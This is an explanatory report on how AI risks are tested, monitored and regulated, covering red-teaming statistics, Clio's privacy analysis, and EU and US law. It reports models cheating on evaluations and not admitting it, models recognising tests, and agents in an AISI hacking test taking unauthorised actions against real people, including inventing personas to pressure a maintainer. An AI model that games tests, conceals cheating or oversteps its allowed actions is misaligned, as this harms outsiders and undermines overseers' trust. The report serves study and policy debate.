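Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations with a new chatbot and none of them goes badly wrong. The chatbot may still fail sometimes, because a rare failure might not have come up. If each conversation fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the testers can't rule out with 95% confidence. For large *n*, it is about

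*p* = 3 / *n*

By the statistical *rule of three*, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03% after 10,000 test conversations without a failure. A service with 1.2 billion weekly users, each having one conversation a week, could then produce up to 360,000 failures a week. To lower that limit to 1,000, testers would need 3.6 million conversations without a failure.

The rule assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. A red team looks for the worst cases, so finding no failures is more reassuring than it would be in ordinary chats, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary users.

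The rule also counts only failures that someone can recognise in a single conversation. Over the month-long companionship trial, people became sadder about conversations ending. Testers could hold millions of separate conversations without seeing that change.

### What can distort a test result

A tester who stops a model too early will underestimate what it could do for a determined attacker, who has no reason to stop at the same point. AISI measures hacking skill partly by *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit also understates the progress from older models to newer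 ones.

Low computing limits matter less for some other tests. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. Extra computing seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. A model can't check its advice about a marriage that way, so low limits are probably not the main weakness in tests for flattery.

Testers' findings also depend on their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions named a single risk and listed its varieties, while others only told testers to make the AI behave badly.

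To find out how much this matters, the researchers took the instructions from five real exercises and had a model rewrite each set to name physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail. An AI attacker then followed the 45 resulting sets in 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models.

The choice of which harm to look for affected the odds of a successful attack nearly as much as the choice of model. Naming a different kind of harm typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching models. These factors would raise a success rate of 17%, roughly the average in the experiment, to about 20% and 21%.

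More specific instructions did not always succeed more often. On GLM-5.2, a well-protected model, instructions that named physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, while those that named a specific severe harm succeeded 5.3% of the time because they triggered refusals. A red team that asked only about the worst harms could therefore overestimate a model's safety.

These figures are rough, because the experiment covered only three kinds of harm and five models, and a single AI judge scored the replies. Human testers might also respond to instructions differently. Still, if testers report few harms of some kind, readers need to know whether the testers had instructions to look for them.

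Models can also distort results by breaking the rules of a task to get a better score. Every model that AISI checked for this tried it at least some of the time. If testers don't notice, they credit the model with a skill it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand and believes that no cheating has inflated their results, but it notes that cheating significantly affected METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

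A model that recognises a test may act more carefully, so a clean result could mean either that the model is safe or that it noticed the test. This evaluation awareness can make a model look better behaved than it is, whereas cheating usually makes it look more capable. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a US government report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), gives this as one reason to keep measuring AI systems after release. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but they can't be sure that a model no longer recognises them as tests.

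### When the test itself does harm

Connecting a test to the real internet can make it more realistic, but it can also put outsiders at risk. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see what the models could do at their best.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

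The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It had no system for watching the test as it happened.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to do so. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because an agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the information it needed.

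One possible explanation is that the agents thought the people were fictional. When AISI published its report, its analysis had found mixed evidence, and it could not be certain how far the agents had believed this or when they had understood that their actions were real.

Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The public can't use the model in the tested configuration. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

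Other tests had gone wrong in similar ways. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, the company found a fourth, dating from January, in records the search had missed. AISI has searched about 40,000 of its own old records, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

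AISI is now restricting internet access and adding live monitoring. These precautions make tests safer for outsiders, but a closed network is less realistic and may be easier for a model to recognise as a test.

### Is the model the right thing to test?

Even a perfect test of a model would leave out the setting in which people use it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one model that helps with creative writing in one product and summarises patient records in another. An invented detail is welcome in a story but could be dangerous in a medical record.

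Some critics think red-teaming, as companies usually practise it, gives false reassurance. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Testers with little time tended to return to harms that were easy to produce, so more difficult ones may have gone untested. Only half the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and there is no common standard for what a company should disclose. The researchers accept that red-teaming is useful, but they argue that treating it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater", a show of safety that reassures regulators more than it protects anyone.

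Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start earlier. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and suggest questions for each. At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and what would happen if the product worked technically but failed socially. A company planning a companion app for lonely teenagers could ask both questions before it had a model to test.

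Members of the public rarely get to ask such questions. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They found that these events let people test finished systems but gave them no direct say in systems still under development. They also want red teams to examine how a company is organised and the society that will use its product. Safety researchers studying the Three Mile Island nuclear accident similarly examined routine working practices as well as the equipment.

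Real incidents give these critics some support. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) used reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, and concluded that harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability. Many cases involved simple, single-purpose systems. For example, Starbucks used software that scheduled staff based on predicted customer numbers. The software worked as intended, but workers' shifts changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. Testing the accuracy of its predictions would not have revealed these effects.

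Hoffmann supports the conclusion with examples rather than a calculated correlation, and the conclusion may not hold for future models. Simple systems were in wide use for years before capable agents existed, so they had many more chances to cause harm. The record also can't show how capability affects disasters that haven't happened, such as an AI-enabled biological attack.

### Do early tests buy time?

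A test of capability can be useful even if it can't predict how much harm will follow. An unskilled criminal can't use an agent to break into a power station until some agent is good enough to do it, so tracking that skill gives defenders some warning. In repeated tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), models progressed from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to tasks in 2025 that typically require at least ten years' experience. AISI similarly argues of its July test that seeing such behaviour early lets people address it before more capable models are in wide use.

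This argument is convincing for national security and attacks on infrastructure, where the harm depends on scarce skills and defenders can use the time to fix software. It is weaker for relationships, because a chatbot needs no rare ability to flatter someone. Privacy falls in between. Better models made it much easier to identify anonymous writers, but whether an agent leaks someone's email depends partly on who gave it access.

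A short test before release may also miss behaviour that emerges later. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model a 24-hour review before using it more widely as an agent inside the company, and the most worrying behaviour emerged only during the monitored use that followed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before release are still necessary, but that developers should rely more on gradual release and live monitoring.

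### Following harm after release

Validated methods for monitoring AI after release are only beginning to appear, according to Rao and colleagues. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for CAISI, which is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They divide monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether a system works as intended, stays in service, serves its users well, resists attack, obeys the law and benefits people on a large scale.

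Each source of evidence suits some of the four areas better than others, and outsiders can see much more of some sources than of others.

| Method | Areas it suits best | Who can see the data |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of a company's own conversations | Social relationships; misuse that threatens national security | The company; outsiders usually get only summaries |
| Incident databases | Infrastructure failures, security breaches and privacy leaks | Anyone, but only for incidents that somebody reported |
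| Field trials | Infrastructure; social relationships | The researchers; the public sees what they publish |
| Public red-teaming | Privacy leaks; harmful advice, especially across languages and cultures | The organisers and often the developers; the public sees what they publish |
| Repeated surveys | Social relationships; how people respond to surveillance | The researchers, who can publish answers without names |

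### How Clio analyses conversations

AI companies hold the most detailed records of how people use chatbots, but having staff read them would invade users' privacy. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns without this. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. For each conversation, Clio records a few facts, such as the language and the number of turns. A model describes the subject and leaves out private details.
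2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and puts conversations with similar lists into groups.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details.
4. Clio sorts the groups, which can number in the thousands, into broader categories.
5. Analysts explore the results on a map, where they can highlight groups that are growing or that safety software has flagged.

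Clio also discards any group with too few users or conversations, and a model removes groups whose summaries still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio's results were 94% accurate, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to repeat the analysis often enough to follow a trend.

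Clio can reveal harm that is invisible in any one conversation. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. A similar analysis could show whether more people each month tell a chatbot that they have nobody else to talk to, but not whether those people are seeing less of their friends. The published study left out business customers, so it reveals little about agents in banks or power companies.

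Clio's privacy protections can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of the system containing artificial medical chats. They assumed the attacker could add conversations to the data and knew a target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats and was almost never wrong. Fewer chats were vulnerable when Clio analysed more of them together, but its automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

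These weaknesses matter more as access widens. In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that lets outside researchers use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude. The company reported that independent auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider that an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, could plant conversations to expose a user. Anthropic is exploring better filters and tighter access. Tighter access would protect users but leave fewer outsiders able to check the company's claims about its own product.

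### Incidents, field trials and surveys

Public incident databases work best for sudden, visible events such as a power failure or a data leak. The AI Incident Database collected more than 1,200 incidents and near misses between November 2020 and October 2025. The OECD's monitor also records events that might lead to harm. One entry, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), covers people who gained access to the restricted model through a contractor. According to the monitor's AI-written explanation, there was a credible potential for harm, but the press account described no actual harm.

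Slow harm rarely produces an entry in an incident database. If a million people each saw their friends slightly less often, newspapers would have no event to report. Hoffmann cites the effect of AI companions on relationships as an example of harm that these databases can't easily capture, and adds that press coverage favours dramatic cases. Mandatory reporting would reduce that bias and give investigators more detail about the systems involved, but it would still depend on someone noticing an incident. Counts of newly published agent tools, such as Stein's, can show where agents are gaining access before anything goes wrong.

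A field trial follows people or organisations as they use a system in ordinary life. For example, a power company could compare working control rooms with and without an AI assistant over a year, instead of relying on a simulator. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies.

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tests models in particular everyday uses. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot from autumn 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 participants tried to make three models give harmful food advice, make mistakes in travel plans, and reveal spoilers for films and television programmes. Spoilers are a harmless substitute for information that a system should protect, so the last scenario could help researchers study privacy. But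 the participants were trying to break the models over a few weeks, so the pilot couldn't show what happens to someone who relies on an AI meal planner for a year.

The pilot also used public red-teaming, which can draw on a much wider range of people than a company's own team. Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that helped run the pilot, later worked with a Singaporean government agency to test models for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Local testers can recognise an insult or bad family advice that an American team might miss. The exercise also produced data for new benchmarks, which developers could run on later models without gathering the testers again.

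Repeated surveys are better suited to slow changes in relationships, because they can include people who have given up chatbots and people who never used them. Each survey must use the same questions and a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in loneliness from 20% to 22% of the population, researchers would need about 6,500 people in each survey. To learn whether chatbots had caused the rise, they would also need randomised trials like the companionship studies. The surveys should begin before a product spreads, because researchers can't measure later how lonely people were without it.

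## Who has to assess these risks, and what do the results change?

By December 2026, the European Union and two American states had passed laws that make AI companies assess the risks of their most capable models. These laws mostly concern sudden disasters, such as a biological attack or a large hack. Few rules anywhere cover the slow changes that only surveys and field trials would reveal.

### What the rules require

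The EU's AI Act has the broadest rules. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers can follow a code of practice to help show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four risks that a company following the code must always assess:

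- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must assess these risks before it puts a model on the market and keep monitoring them afterwards. It must give testers enough time, at least 20 working days for most risks, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable.

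The code also requires companies to look for other systemic risks. Its examples include harm to infrastructure, privacy and public mental health, so it touches on all four areas. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. A chatbot can flatter people or make them dependent without such capabilities, so a company could argue that it need not assess either. Early drafts also named infringement of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Keeping it would have given privacy a firmer place in the code.

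In the United States, federal testing is formally voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed agencies to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order sets no penalty for refusing and creates no licensing requirement. It also directs officials to help hospitals, banks and utilities get AI tools for defence, but includes no benchmark for biological weapons and does not mention emotional dependence.

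California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision.

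This definition leaves out nearly all structural harm, such as a gradual rise in loneliness, because such harm doesn't come from a single incident. It also leaves out a blackout that began when an operator trusted an AI model's wrong answer, however much damage the blackout did. The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government too, so it doesn't cover a model's bad advice to the Pentagon.

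New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. The amended text from the New York State Senate gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. But the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90% from the original $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for each later one. They also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final act also dropped the outside audits required in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

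California has a separate law for companion chatbots, SB 243, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI, have a protocol for conversations about self-harm, and remind children every three hours that they are not talking to a person. TechInformed reports that users who can show an injury may sue. The law regulates how chatbots behave but doesn't require anyone to test whether they make people dependent.

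A newer Californian law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, goes further for children. It replaces SB 243's rules for minors and makes operators assess the risks to children before they release a new chatbot, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). By default, children may use a chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Character.AI's users average two hours a day, so the daily limit would mainly affect heavy users. The law is the first in the country to require independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). New Californian laws normally take effect the following January.

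| Rule | Who has the main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Developers of models that pose systemic risk | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| US executive order | Nobody outside government; developers may volunteer | None | In effect |
| California SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | $1 million per violation | In force |
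| New York RAISE Act | The same developers, for models in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Enforceable from January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Damages to injured users | In force |
| California SB 1119 | Operators that let children use companion chatbots | Civil liability | Signed |

The information about the EU penalties comes from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The thresholds in the two state laws could miss some capable models, because a developer with efficient methods might need fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train one. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the definitions in the state's law by January 2027.

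### Which areas the rules leave out

As one would expect, the duty to test is generally firmest for weapons and cyberattacks, and weakest for emotional dependence and gradual loss of privacy.

| Area | Firmest duty to assess | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Weapons and cyberattacks, under the EU code and SB 53 | Models that advise armed forces |
| Critical infrastructure | Cyberattacks on it, under the EU code | Operators who rely too much on AI; errors that many companies share |
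| Privacy | Only as a possible further risk under the EU code | Deanonymisation and cheap surveillance |
| Social relationships | Companion chatbots for children, under SB 1119 | Dependence and flattery among adults |

Companies usually assess these risks themselves, and the main exception is for children. SB 53 lets a company assess biological weapons risk under a plan it wrote itself, while SB 1119 will require independent audits of companion chatbots. Adults still fall under the usual approach, because most of SB 1119 stops applying once an operator has established that a user is an adult.

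The infrastructure gap should narrow once the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses apply, because those uses include AI that helps to keep electricity or water supplies safe. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027.

Data protection laws still govern how companies handle personal information. But none of the rules in the table explicitly requires developers to test for deanonymisation, even though it is easier to measure than loneliness.

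### What has changed in practice

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could take a model off the market. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, it used export controls to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, an action the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Anthropic withdrew the model and restored it on 1 July.

It is much less clear whether a test result led to the withdrawal. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to security fears. A commentary, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, suggests that officials were not very worried about the model and wanted to punish a company that had resisted them over military uses of Claude. Outsiders would need to see the government's evidence to judge between these explanations.

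OpenAI also restricted the initial release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release the model only to users the government had vetted. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. The restriction is well documented, but it is again unclear which test result, if any, led to it.

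The European Commission has so far asked companies for information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) links the requests to that summer's incidents, in which agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. But according to Mondaq, the Commission asked the 30 or more companies that had not published summaries of their training data about that data and copyright. It sent the safety questions to a separate, unnamed group that included some of the most advanced developers.

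In September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has yet to show how bad a test result would have to be before it acted.

The clearest link between testing and a product change is in biology, where three leading developers added safeguards in 2025, saying they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices. AISI's attempts to break such safeguards give some outside evidence that protections improved.

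A company's promise about future models is weaker evidence than a safeguard that outsiders have tried to break. SB 53 makes such promises more credible because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published plan. But the developer can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Changes to companion chatbots have mostly followed deaths and lawsuits. Character.AI stopped teenagers from talking to its chatbots after a bereaved mother sued. SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which later supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

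### Who should do the testing?

Supporters of binding rules doubt that governments can rely on what companies choose to reveal. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that officials would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and their own suspicions to enforce SB 53. After the agent incidents of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more information about how companies use models internally.

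The Medicare breach, for example, injured nobody and apparently did not involve deceiving OpenAI, so it probably would not count as a "critical safety incident" that SB 53 requires a company to report. If companies have to report only disasters, regulators will miss many of the incidents that could warn of them.

Opponents fear that a government could misuse the power to approve models. A developer earns nothing from a model it can't release, so officials could demand concessions in return for approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials might first make demands for the public good and eventually demand limits on speech. The Pentagon dispute makes this fear reasonable, since one judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. RANE adds that restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

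The events of June support both sides. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the voluntary scheme became compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours lighter regulation, agrees. The administration reportedly finished the scheme's details in early August but did not publish them. Just Security argues that a formal licensing system would need a legal basis, which the executive order does not provide. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would give officials less room to act on a grudge than the unpublished scheme does, but it would also make their power permanent.

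The argument for voluntary testing is that it can change as fast as the models do. A law that had named a particular virology exam in 2023 would be nearly useless now, because models beat experts on most such exams. The EU code avoids this problem by requiring up-to-date methods without naming specific tests. A weakness of voluntary testing is that companies have less reason to take part the more they have to hide.

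A third approach is to regulate uses instead of models. The AI Act already bans some harmful manipulation and unfair scoring of people, whichever model is behind it. SB 1119 applies to companies that run companion chatbots, even if another company built the model. This approach suits harms that depend on the product, such as pressure on lonely users to stay in an app. It works badly against terrorists, who will ignore a ban on misuse, and it comes too late once people have downloaded an open-weight model. Governments therefore have good reason to test before release whether models can help with weapons, and to regulate companion chatbots as products.

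Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as Transformer noted on 13 June. The proposal is more credible because Anthropic would have to obey the rule too. But the company could also benefit from it, because it already has large testing teams and smaller rivals might struggle to meet the same standard.

Relying on developers' own assessments also lets them choose much of what is measured. Under SB 53, each company sets the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. Under the EU code, each company decides which further risks are systemic and what level of risk is acceptable, although the Commission can run its own evaluation if it doubts the company's answers. Hiring outside testers doesn't solve this if the company has already decided what they should look for. The experiment by Feffer and colleagues showed that what testers find depends partly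 on which harms their instructions name. If a regulator added deanonymisation or emotional dependence to the compulsory list, testers might find problems that current tests miss.
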